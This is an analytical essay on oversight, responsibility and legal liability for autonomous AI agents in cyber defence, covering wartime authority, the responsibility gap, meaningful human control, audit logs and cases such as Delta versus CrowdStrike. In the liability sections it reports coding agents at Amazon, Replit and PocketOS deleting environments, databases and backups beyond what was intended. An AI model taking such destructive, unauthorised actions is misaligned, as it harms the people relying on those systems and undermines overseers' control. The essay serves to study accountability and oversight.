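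The exercise did not test whether this would work. Each executive proposed ways of handling the crisis and officers asked questions, but nobody simulated the attacks move by move. Several of the companies sell the kind of tools under discussion, so their enthusiasm for automation is unsurprising. Eubank came away with 19 points to consider, none of them a product, and Breaking Defense reports that the exercise gave no definitive answers.

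The officials were also talking about the Army's own networks. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the purpose was to learn how AI could secure them, not how the Army might use it offensively. The reasons for letting an agent disconnect Army computers during a war are poor reasons for letting it disable computers abroad, because a mistaken disconnection interrupts some of the Army's own service, while a mistaken strike may draw another country into the conflict.

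### Approval, delegation or wartime autonomy

Requiring a person to approve every effect on someone else's system causes a delay, but the delay does less harm than it may seem, because the defender can usually block the hostile address, isolate its own machines or restore from backups in the meantime. In the earlier delegation rule, D is the damage that a real attack does during the wait, and W is the harm done by a wrong action. For an external action, D should include only the damage that these internal measures cannot prevent, and W may include a foreign government's response, so waiting is usually the better choice.

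The exceptions are attacks that the defender cannot stop from within its own network. If a single foreign server is about to send 100,000 infected machines a command to erase themselves, and the machines' owners are spread across the country, disabling that server may be the only way to stop the attack in time. A government could prepare by keeping an approver on duty who has access to legal and diplomatic advice. An approver who sees only the agent's summary would probably miss many mistakes, as the analysts in earlier experiments did.

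Delegating the decision to military commanders is faster than asking a president or minister, and the commanders know the operation better. Rules of engagement can work like a mandate, limiting targets and effects. But a commander may not know that diplomats are close to an agreement with the country in question, or that an intelligence agency is using the same server. Checking with other agencies takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

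Whether the commander then delegates to software also matters. Burak Oktenli, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that if a system acts before anyone can intervene, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". Oktenli would put the check on authority outside the AI model, so that an enemy could not get past it by manipulating the model. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a fixed time and abort if no authorisation arrived. Low-stakes, reversible actions could go ahead without authorisation.

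An enemy could exploit this default by jamming communications so that no authorisation arrives, which might be fatal when a weapon is defending a ship. The default is much easier to accept for a cyber agent, because aborting an action outside its own network leaves that network's defences running. Oktenli's essay does not test its argument, but on this point its reasoning fits cyber operations better than the battlefield.

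The case for more autonomy in war is that much of the harm from escalation has already happened. The two sides are already fighting and expect attacks, so neither is likely to mistake a disabled server for the start of a war. Waiting for approval may also lead to deaths. This argument is reasonable for targets that belong only to the enemy's forces.

It is weaker for everything else. Countries that stayed out of the war can still join it, and attackers will keep using their servers as relays. The conflict between the two enemies can also get worse. If an agent disables a network that also carries warnings of nuclear attack, the other side may fear that a nuclear strike is coming. The July testing instruction covers part of this danger by requiring staff to identify possible interactions with nuclear command systems before they finalise a test plan. But staff use that assessment to set limits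 on the test, and a real network may have connections that nobody found beforehand.

A government that wants wider wartime authority has to control how that authority begins and ends. If a rise in the number of attacks activates it automatically, an adversary can trigger it, and so can a third party posing as the adversary. A named official should therefore activate it, for a stated period and against a stated enemy. The authority should lapse unless that official renews it. Otherwise an agent that has lost contact could keep attacking after a ceasefire, and the other side would have to decide whether the ceasefire was genuine.

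On the present evidence, a human should approve each action that affects foreign systems in peacetime. In war, commanders could reasonably approve a list of specific military targets in advance and let an agent choose when to act, provided it checks that the facts behind the approval still hold and stops if they do not. Letting an agent choose its own foreign targets would require it to attribute attacks reliably within seconds, and investigators still sometimes need weeks.

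## Who is responsible for a delegated decision

Suppose a hospital has authorised an AI agent to cut outside companies' connections to its network without human approval. One of these companies supplies dialysis fluid. Its software checks the hospital's stock levels once an hour and schedules a delivery when they run low. One Friday night the supplier installs a new version that checks them hundreds of times a minute. The agent mistakes this for an attack and disconnects the supplier at 3:00 on Saturday morning. Nobody notices until Monday, when the hospital runs short of fluid and has to postpone twelve patients' dialysis.

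Asking who was responsible could mean asking who caused the harm, who is to blame, who has to explain it or who has to pay for it, and the answers can differ. The agent, the supplier's new software and the head of security who signed the mandate all helped cause the harm. A person who helped cause harm is to blame only if they should have acted differently and could have. The head of security owes the patients an explanation even if the decision was sensible. The hospital or its insurer may have to pay even if nobody did anything wrong.

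Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, draws similar distinctions with the example of Herbert, a personnel executive who turns down a job applicant. A panel finds Herbert responsible for discrimination. The finding could mean that Herbert deserves a penalty (accountability), that Herbert must justify the choice (answerability), or that the choice shows what kind of person Herbert is (attributability). Organisations that appoint an "accountable person" for an AI system usually mean someone who has to explain what it did, but readers may think this person will be to blame for whatever happens.

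### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be to blame comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns as it works can do things that neither its maker nor its operator could predict.
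3. People often cannot make up for this by supervising the machine, because it works too fast or has better information than they do.
4. Some of its actions are therefore under nobody's control.
5. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

According to Matthias, ordinary machines do not cause this problem because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, since everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Suppose instead that an elevator that learns from traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator changed its own settings after delivery, so nobody could have predicted the delay.

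Most of today's AI agents run on a model that does not change between versions, so they are not learning machines in quite this sense. The second premise still applies to them, because they choose their own steps and nobody can list every step in advance.

In the hospital example, the vendor knew nothing about this supplier, the head of security did not know about the supplier's new software, and the agent acted before an analyst could look, so nobody controlled this particular disconnection. But the head of security could have predicted that the agent would sometimes disconnect a legitimate company. If that happens once a month, the hospital should expect about twelve such mistakes a year. It can exempt the companies that patients depend on without knowing which companies the mistakes will affect.

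Matthias rejects this kind of answer. He argues that even if we know 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, errors can still happen, so the statistic does not help decide who is responsible. That seems right about the error itself but wrong about the decision to use the machine. People are often to blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out, as when a driver speeds past a school.

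The argument is stronger if the hospital took every sensible precaution. If it tested the agent for six months without a false disconnection, asked suppliers to announce software changes and had someone check deliveries every day, and the harm happened anyway, then probably nobody is to blame. The same is true of many accidents without AI, including one of Matthias's own examples, in which a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Society bears the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

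Learning machines could change how often this happens. Matthias is right to worry about that, but mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Even when nobody is to blame for the postponed dialysis, the hospital can still require someone to explain it, and someone can still pay compensation.

### Choosing to deploy, and sharing the blame

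One reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to use the agent is responsible for what it does. An earlier choice can make people responsible for something they could not control when it happened. A drunk driver who is unable to brake in time is still responsible, because he chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use this example and add that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result.

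An organization sometimes has little choice but to use an agent. Matthias argues that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, and a hospital that waits for approval before every disconnection may lose its patient records to ransomware. That pressure may excuse the decision to use an agent, but it does not excuse letting the agent cut off the dialysis supplier, because the head of security also chose the agent's limits.

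A person who deploys a system also has to rely on other people's work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot, who ought to check before a flight that the cockpit systems will let them do their job. The pilot also depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics to have done theirs, and if one of those people failed, the responsibility may lie with that person. Designers therefore have a duty to make checks like the pilot's possible. If the hospital's vendor knew that its agent mistook bursts of harmless requests for attacks and did not disclose this, much of the blame moves to the vendor.

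Another reply is that several people can share responsibility, and one person's blame does not reduce another's. If two caretakers both leave a fire door locked, each is fully to blame. In the hospital case, the supplier could have announced its new software, the vendor could have tested the agent on sudden changes in traffic, and the head of security could have exempted medical suppliers.

Sharing responsibility works badly when nobody has a definite job. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a result that it is hard to identify anyone who answers for it, and each can truthfully point to the others. It is much easier to hold the supplier's manager to a rule such as "tell the hospital 48 hours before changing the ordering software" than to a general duty to keep the hospital's network safe.

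### The moral crumple zone

Now suppose that the hospital required approval for each disconnection and a night analyst approved this one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that this closes the gap in responsibility, even though a person made the decision. The paper describes how people blame the human nearest to an accident even if that person had little control over the automated system. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

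One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and the control room's design had misled the operators.

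In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor and this plane still had the old ones.

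Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. Yet the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

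Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident, and that what the operator could have known also matters.

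These few famous accidents do not show how common the pattern is. The operators also made mistakes. The Uber driver appears to have been looking down just before the crash, and Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. The concept is most useful as a warning against investigations that look no further than the last person at the controls.

The hospital's night analyst is in much the same position as those operators. At 3:00 the approval screen reads "Disconnect external host, 640 requests a minute, confidence 94%." It does not mention dialysis, and thirty other requests are waiting. The analyst approves, and the log records the analyst's name as the approver. On Monday the hospital can truthfully say that a member of staff approved the disconnection.

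But reviewers in the experiments described earlier approved many of the bad requests they saw, so the hospital could have predicted that an analyst would approve some like this. To decide how much blame the analyst deserves, an investigator would have to find out whether the analyst could see what the connection was for, had time to check, knew how the agent makes mistakes and could refuse without getting into trouble. The analyst would deserve some blame if the screen had named the dialysis supplier at the top and the analyst had not read it. A manager who had set a target of forty approvals an hour would deserve more blame than the analyst.

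A senior person can be a crumple zone too. Suppose the board names the head of security as the agent's accountable owner but refuses to pay for testing, and the vendor's contract does not let customers change the agent's limits. The head of security would then be accountable for the agent without being able to control it, and would take the blame for decisions the board and the vendor made.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

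Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define the control a person needs to be fairly held responsible for an autonomous system. They set two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. To test this, one can ask whether the agent would have cut the connection if the stock requests had been a real attack, left it alone if they were harmless, and acted differently because patients depended on this supplier. The hospital's agent fails the second test, and it also fails the third if it has no information about patients.

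A system can get the right answers for a while without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, an agent that responds to the number of requests will look accurate until a harmless program sends a lot of them.

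Designers can improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. Self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have their own lanes. The hospital could move its medical orders to a separate connection that the agent cannot cut.

Tracking does not make a system's actions good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, still has meaningful control over it and is therefore clearly to blame.

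**Tracing** means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both conditions, so there is a responsibility gap. The same could happen between an AI vendor and a hospital.

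To satisfy this condition, the person an organisation names as responsible needs the right training, and the system has to make it technically possible for them to act. Kozlovski points out that designating the safety driver as responsible would not be enough in the Uber case.

The conditions apply to the forms of oversight like this:

| Form of oversight | Does the system track human reasons? | To whom does its conduct trace? |
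|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The reviewer can add reasons the agent missed, if the request reveals them | The reviewer, if they understand the agent and are able to refuse |
| Human on the loop | It depends on the agent until the person watching steps in | The person watching, but only for harm they had time to recognise and stop |
| Human in command | It depends on what the mandate's author foresaw and on checks for changed facts | The author, if they understand the agent and expect to answer for it |

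No form of oversight automatically meets either condition. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* treats merely having an operator in the decision chain as too loose a requirement, and the case of the hospital's night analyst illustrates why.

Experts on weapons disagree about whether control requires a human decision close to the moment of action. The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a person must decide shortly before each attack. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for planning attacks, even if nobody approves the final step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance, but doubt that following a procedure is enough. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before using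 an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could take it over, whether staff could switch it off immediately and how well its operators were trained.

In cyber response, this favours human-in-command oversight over a hurried approval, provided the person in command can answer such questions. A head of security who has tested the agent on the hospital's own suppliers meets the tracing condition better than an analyst who sees one line of text, but a head of security who has only read the vendor's brochure does not.

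Kozlovski argues that tracking has a problem because reasons do not always favour one action over the others. Suppose the traffic might be a real attack on 200,000 patients' records. Disconnecting the supplier protects the records, while leaving it connected protects the dialysis patients. Privacy and treatment cannot be weighed on a common scale, and reasonable people could choose either. An agent that always disconnects puts the records first, whether or not anyone at the hospital chose that policy. A clinician and the head of security should therefore make the choice beforehand and write down their reasons, so that somebody can explain it later.

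### Can accountability be delegated?

A common maxim in armies and companies is that authority can be delegated but accountability cannot. Annett and Giordano take this position on military AI, writing that accountability must remain anchored in human authority even when decisions become more distributed. They state this as a requirement without arguing for it. The maxim itself does not explain why someone who delegates authority remains accountable.

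Someone who delegates a task normally keeps the power to set limits, check the work and take the task back. Anyone with such a power can fairly be required to explain how they used it. Delegating the task does not remove the power, so it does not remove the duty to explain. It does not follow that the person is to blame whenever the task goes wrong.

The military doctrine of command responsibility makes the same distinction, holding commanders guilty because of their own failures, not simply because they were in charge. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes, if the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish them, and if the crimes resulted from the commander's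 failure to control the forces properly.

Courts have differed on when commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes. In 1945 a US military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control his troops in the Philippines. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, two justices dissented, and one objected that nobody had charged Yamashita with ordering the crimes or even knowing about them. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They found that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for Bemba to direct an investigation from another country.

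This is a good moral model for human-in-command oversight. The head of security deserves blame for the dialysis case if they had effective control of the agent, should have known that it might cut off suppliers, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent this. If the hospital had already seen the agent disconnect two harmless companies that month, the head of security should have known. The duty to punish needs changing, because punishing software achieves nothing. The equivalent would be to suspend the agent, correct the fault and tell the people it harmed.

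The comparison between soldiers and agents has limits. A soldier who commits a crime shares the blame with the commander, but an agent cannot, so there may be pressure to put its share on the person above it. Soldiers can also question an order that makes no sense. Commanders have a lifetime's experience of how people behave, but an agent may fail in ways that this experience would not lead them to expect. Testing is therefore a larger part of the commander's duty, and it is harder to judge whether the commander "should have known" about a failure.

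US aviation regulations are stricter than command responsibility. They make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Elish objects that control of a modern aircraft is spread among software, designers and managers, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. The rule is useful during a flight because everyone knows who decides. It is a much worse guide to blame after a crash than command responsibility, which at least considers what the commander could have known and done.

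### Reconstructing a decision from records

An investigator has to know what happened at 3:00 to apply any of these tests. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review, quotes a recommendation by the engineers' association IEEE that automated weapons should keep audit trails to help guarantee accountability. Hospitals and companies need the same kind of audit trails for agents that can disconnect systems.

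The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a record of what happened. In the deleted-database case that Ghanem recounts, Fortune (2025) reported that when the user, Jason Lemkin, questioned Replit's agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands. The model generated that reply after the event, so it might be accurate, but it is not a record of what led to the deletion. A differently worded question might have produced a different explanation.

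Kang and colleagues set out in SecODD what the records should contain. Each command should carry identifiers for the exact model, instructions, policy and playbook behind it, and go into a log that the agent cannot rewrite. For each organisation involved, they list its role, authority, duty and evidence:

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation that uses the agent, through its SOC supervisor | Take control back, halt the agent, suspend its authority | Write the permitted set, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides and reversals | Versions of the permitted set, approval logs, drill records, records of halts |
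| AI security vendor | Send out safety updates, warn of changes in performance, withdraw playbooks | Test the conditions in which the product works, disclose known limits, deliver updates on time | Model and policy versions, proof of updates, results of attack tests and trial runs |
| Hired SOC | Report incidents to a registry, hold actions that await approval | Monitor as agreed, preserve data, cooperate with investigators | Log of referrals, service reports, incident statements, record of handing over evidence |

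The table addresses the problem of many hands by linking each organisation's power to a duty and to a document that would show whether it fulfilled that duty. In Kang and colleagues' data migration example, the review traces the failure to three parties. The user had not given the agent the maintenance calendar, the supplier had not dealt with the agent's sensitivity to changing data, and the infrastructure provider had not delivered adequate logs.

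Kang and colleagues also list seven conditions that an organisation must meet to show that it took due care. They call the set a "Mitigation Safe Harbor" and require all of it for high-impact actions:

1. It has a dated version of the permitted set and a list of forbidden actions.
2. A person authorises high-impact actions beforehand and can review them within the override time.
3. Independent testers have attacked the system and watched it in trial runs where it could not act.
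4. The logs would reveal any tampering.
5. It installs safety updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff can override the agent through several channels and rehearse this on a published schedule.
7. It reports incidents to the competent registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

The conditions are a way to organise the evidence, and meeting them does not give anyone legal immunity, despite the name. Some of the thresholds are crude. By default, the records pass if 95% of the required items are available, so they could pass with 19 of 20 items even if the missing one is the mandate in force at the time.

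Finally, Kang and colleagues combine the findings into a score for the organisation that used the agent:

L = α·[outside mandate] + β(1 − override probability) + γ·[conditions breached]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The weights α, β and γ are for whoever sets the policy to choose. Suppose that the hospital's mandate had in fact exempted medical suppliers, but the agent disconnected this one anyway. The chance that a qualified person could have overridden it in time was 0.9, and the hospital met all seven conditions. With invented weights of 1, the score is:

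L = 1 + (1 − 0.9) + 0 = 1.1

Here is how the score changes in other versions of the case:

| Case | Outside mandate | Override probability | Conditions breached | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate exempts medical suppliers | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Mandate allows any disconnection | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mandate allows any disconnection, few staff on duty, logs missing | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |

Kang and colleagues call L a measurement model, not a way to calculate damages. It does not measure guilt either, since a policymaker who set α to 5 would raise the first score to 5.1 without changing anything the hospital did. The score is the same whether the agent disconnects a dialysis supplier or a stationery supplier. It also covers only the hospital, so if a faulty vendor update made the agent exceed its limits, the hospital's score would still go up.

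Worse, the first two rows show that an organisation could lower its score just by writing a wider mandate. A hospital that carefully exempted its medical suppliers scores 1.1, while one that let the agent disconnect anybody scores 0.1, although the second hospital is more to blame. Investigators should therefore judge whether the mandate was reasonable before they check whether the agent obeyed it.

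The override term can also misrepresent blame. A high override probability lowers the score because the hospital arranged for someone to be able to step in. But if the duty manager recognised the mistake, had ten minutes to reverse it and went back to sleep, the manager is more to blame because they could have stopped it. L is a useful list of things to look up, but adding them together loses most of what matters for blame.

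### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Companies already dispute who is to blame when an AI agent is involved in an outage. These cases come from software development, but they raise the same questions about permission and approval as cyber defence does.

In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had at least two outages involving its own AI tools. One of them interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours in mid-December, according to the Reuters version in The Standard. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." The newspaper's sources said that the tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them and that nobody had required a second person's approval, according to The Decoder. An employee called the outages "small but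 entirely foreseeable", Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. It called the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false.

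Amazon does not deny that engineers were using Kiro, and the newspaper's sources also pointed to permissions, so the two accounts disagree mostly about which cause deserves the blame. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without the broad permissions. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but might well have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon's statement shows that access controls were a cause, but not that the agent's choice was irrelevant.

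Amazon also sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer "user error". The phrase draws attention to the engineer at the keyboard, as in Elish's cases. But Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, so the people involved seem not to have known what the agent could do. If so, the tracing condition failed. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which adds a human to the loop. In doing so, it treated the outage as a weakness in its procedures and not just one engineer's mistake.

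A second dispute followed in March, when Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one lasting six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted this before the meeting to discuss them. The *Financial Times* had seen both versions.

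Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon later described the cause as unrelated to AI, saying its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have, according to Fortune (2026).

A person was in the loop here, since the agent only gave advice. The engineer may deserve some blame for not checking that advice. Some blame may also belong to whoever left the old page in the wiki, whoever connected the agent to it and whoever allowed one change to affect so much of the site. Deleting the reference to AI may have been an honest correction or an attempt to protect the company's AI programme, and outsiders cannot tell which. An investigator would need the reason for the edit as well as the two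 versions.

Customers sometimes blame the vendors instead. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and Railway, whose system wiped the backups along with the database. This is Crane's account. To divide the blame fairly, an investigator would need to know who gave the agent a credential that could delete live data, and whether Railway had warned its customers that deleting a database would also delete its backups.

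## Who is liable in law

The law can require a company to pay for an AI agent's mistake even if nobody is morally to blame for it. It can also leave a victim without compensation when somebody is morally to blame.

Suppose the manufacturer hires an outside SOC, which monitors the network with a software vendor's AI agent. As in Kang and colleagues' migration example, the agent mistakes a planned move of the order records for ransomware and disconnects the ordering server. The interruption damages the records, and nobody can place an order for three days. The manufacturer loses £2 million, and one of its customers, a small wheelchair maker, runs out of parts and loses £300,000.

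| Party | Main duty | Who can enforce it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Supply its customers as promised | The customer | Whether its standard terms protect it |
| Its board | Oversee security with reasonable care | Regulators, the company, sometimes shareholders | How closely directors must examine an agent |
| Its head of security | Do the job carefully, and not mislead investors or investigators | Employer, regulators, prosecutors | Whether signing a mandate creates duties to outsiders |
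| The analyst | Do the job carefully | Employer | How far workload excuses a bad approval |
| The hired SOC | Use reasonable care and skill | The manufacturer, regulators | Whether the manufacturer's consent shifts the loss |
| The software vendor | Keep to its contract and sell a safe product | Buyers, injured people | Whether a wrong judgement is a defect |

### What the customer can claim

The wheelchair maker's best claim is under its contract with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer promised parts by a certain date, it broke that promise whether or not anyone was careless. But suppliers' standard terms often exclude liability for lost profits. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from relying on such a term if it is unreasonable, though the Act does not cover most international sales.

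Without a useful contract, the customer would have to prove negligence, and English courts rarely award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the cable that powered a factory. The Court of Appeal made them pay £768 for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 the factory would have earned from further melts while the power was off. The wheelchair maker's lost sales resemble those lost earnings, so it would probably have no claim against the SOC or the vendor either, unless one of them had taken on responsibility to it directly.

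A patient has a stronger case. If a hospital's agent cuts off the dialysis supplier and a patient falls seriously ill, the patient can claim for physical injury because hospitals owe their patients a duty of care. The patient still has to prove that somebody was careless and that the missed treatment caused the illness.

### What the contract with the SOC allows

The manufacturer can claim its own loss from the SOC, but the contract will probably limit the amount. Managed-response agreements commonly cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees, exclude lost profits and record that the customer authorises the provider to isolate machines. If the fees are £150,000 a year, a cap of one year's fees would limit the manufacturer to 7.5% of its £2 million loss.

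English law requires the SOC to use reasonable care and skill. Courts generally uphold liability caps negotiated between businesses of similar bargaining power. Many contracts lift the cap for gross negligence, but English law has no settled definition of that term, so the contract should define it.

The two companies would also argue about who made the decision. If the SOC's analyst phoned the manufacturer's duty manager, who agreed to the disconnection, the SOC would argue that the manufacturer chose it. If the agent acted alone, the outcome would depend largely on its mandate. A manufacturer that makes the mandate part of the contract can treat any action outside it as a breach, without proving that anyone was careless. It could also negotiate a higher liability cap for such actions, since the provider is better placed than the customer to prevent them.

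### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is suing CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its losses at more than $500 million. The suit is the most prominent test of whether a customer can overcome the liability limits in a security vendor's contract, though it does not involve an AI agent.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia allowed much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to proceed, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports. Delta can try to prove gross negligence, which in Georgia means the absence of even slight care. It alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer. The judge held that the allegations were enough to state a claim, according to AirlineGeeks'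 *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, but at that stage had to read them in Delta's favour, and they remain unproven.

Accounts differ on which claims the judge dismissed in Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports that all claims survived except two that were withdrawn. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge dismissed the fraud, product liability and deceptive-practice claims. Both report that Delta may pursue claims for gross negligence and for unauthorised access to its computers, which Georgia law calls computer trespass.

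The trespass claim matters more for AI agents. CrowdStrike argues that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems. Delta alleges that the update was installed on its machines without its knowledge or consent. If a vendor's agent isolates a server that the customer had exempted, the vendor could face the same argument, because the customer's settings would be evidence of what the customer had authorised.

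Gross negligence would be harder to prove against the vendor of an AI agent than against CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's update crashed Windows machines in the same way everywhere, so testing it on one machine could have exposed the fault. An agent may perform well on a thousand networks and then misread a migration on the next. A vendor that had never tested its agent on a migration would be in a weaker legal position than one that had tested it only on other kinds of migration.

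Delta may not recover most of its loss even if it wins. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects Georgia law to limit any damages to a few million dollars, according to the news site 2LT. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame Delta's slow recovery on its old systems and its refusal of help. The manufacturer could face a similar argument if it had no tested way to reconnect its server.

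### Whether insurance pays

Many cyber insurance policies cover income lost to an attack. The manufacturer was not attacked, so it needs cover for "system failure", an unplanned outage without an attack. Its insurer might argue that the outage was deliberate because the agent did what the manufacturer had authorised. A policy that expressly covers mistaken automated containment would avoid this dispute.

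Most policies also have a waiting period. If it is 12 hours and the losses are spread evenly over the three days, about £333,000 of the £2 million is uninsured. With the same waiting period, the insurer would pay nothing for a wrong disconnection that lasts ten hours.

Airlines have spent years arguing about which costs their cyber insurance covers. Southwest Airlines' policy covered costs it would not have incurred "but for" an interruption. In January 2026 a federal court in Texas read those words broadly, in Southwest's favour, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas federal court hands cyber policyholders major win in Southwest Airlines coverage*. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer refuses to pay for losses from the CrowdStrike outage because it says third parties have already compensated the airline in full. The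 manufacturer should therefore keep records of each extra cost and of any refund from the SOC.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A contract cannot exclude this liability.

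The directive leaves out most of what businesses lose in a wrongful containment:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| An employee's family photographs, which the agent deletes from a laptop | Yes, if they were not for professional use |
| The manufacturer's damaged order records | No |
| Equipment that a business uses only for work | No |
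| The wheelchair maker's lost sales | No |

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company cannot, even for property damage. The hospital that used the agent can be sued under the directive only if it also made the product or changed it substantially. A patient would claim against the vendor under the directive and against the hospital under ordinary national law.

To help the patient prove a defect, a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the vendor refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The vendor also generally remains liable for any defect its own later updates introduce.

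It is unclear when an agent's wrong decision amounts to a defect. The test is the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. People cannot expect an agent never to isolate the wrong machine, but they can probably expect one sold to hospitals not to disconnect medical suppliers because the suppliers' stock checks became more frequent. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software that a customer downloads.

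The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The wheelchair maker therefore still depends on each country's law.

### What boards have to do

Regulators can act even if no customer recovers anything. The main EU law is the NIS2 Directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024, although many were late. It covers hospitals, hired SOCs and makers of goods such as machinery and vehicles, mostly above a certain size.

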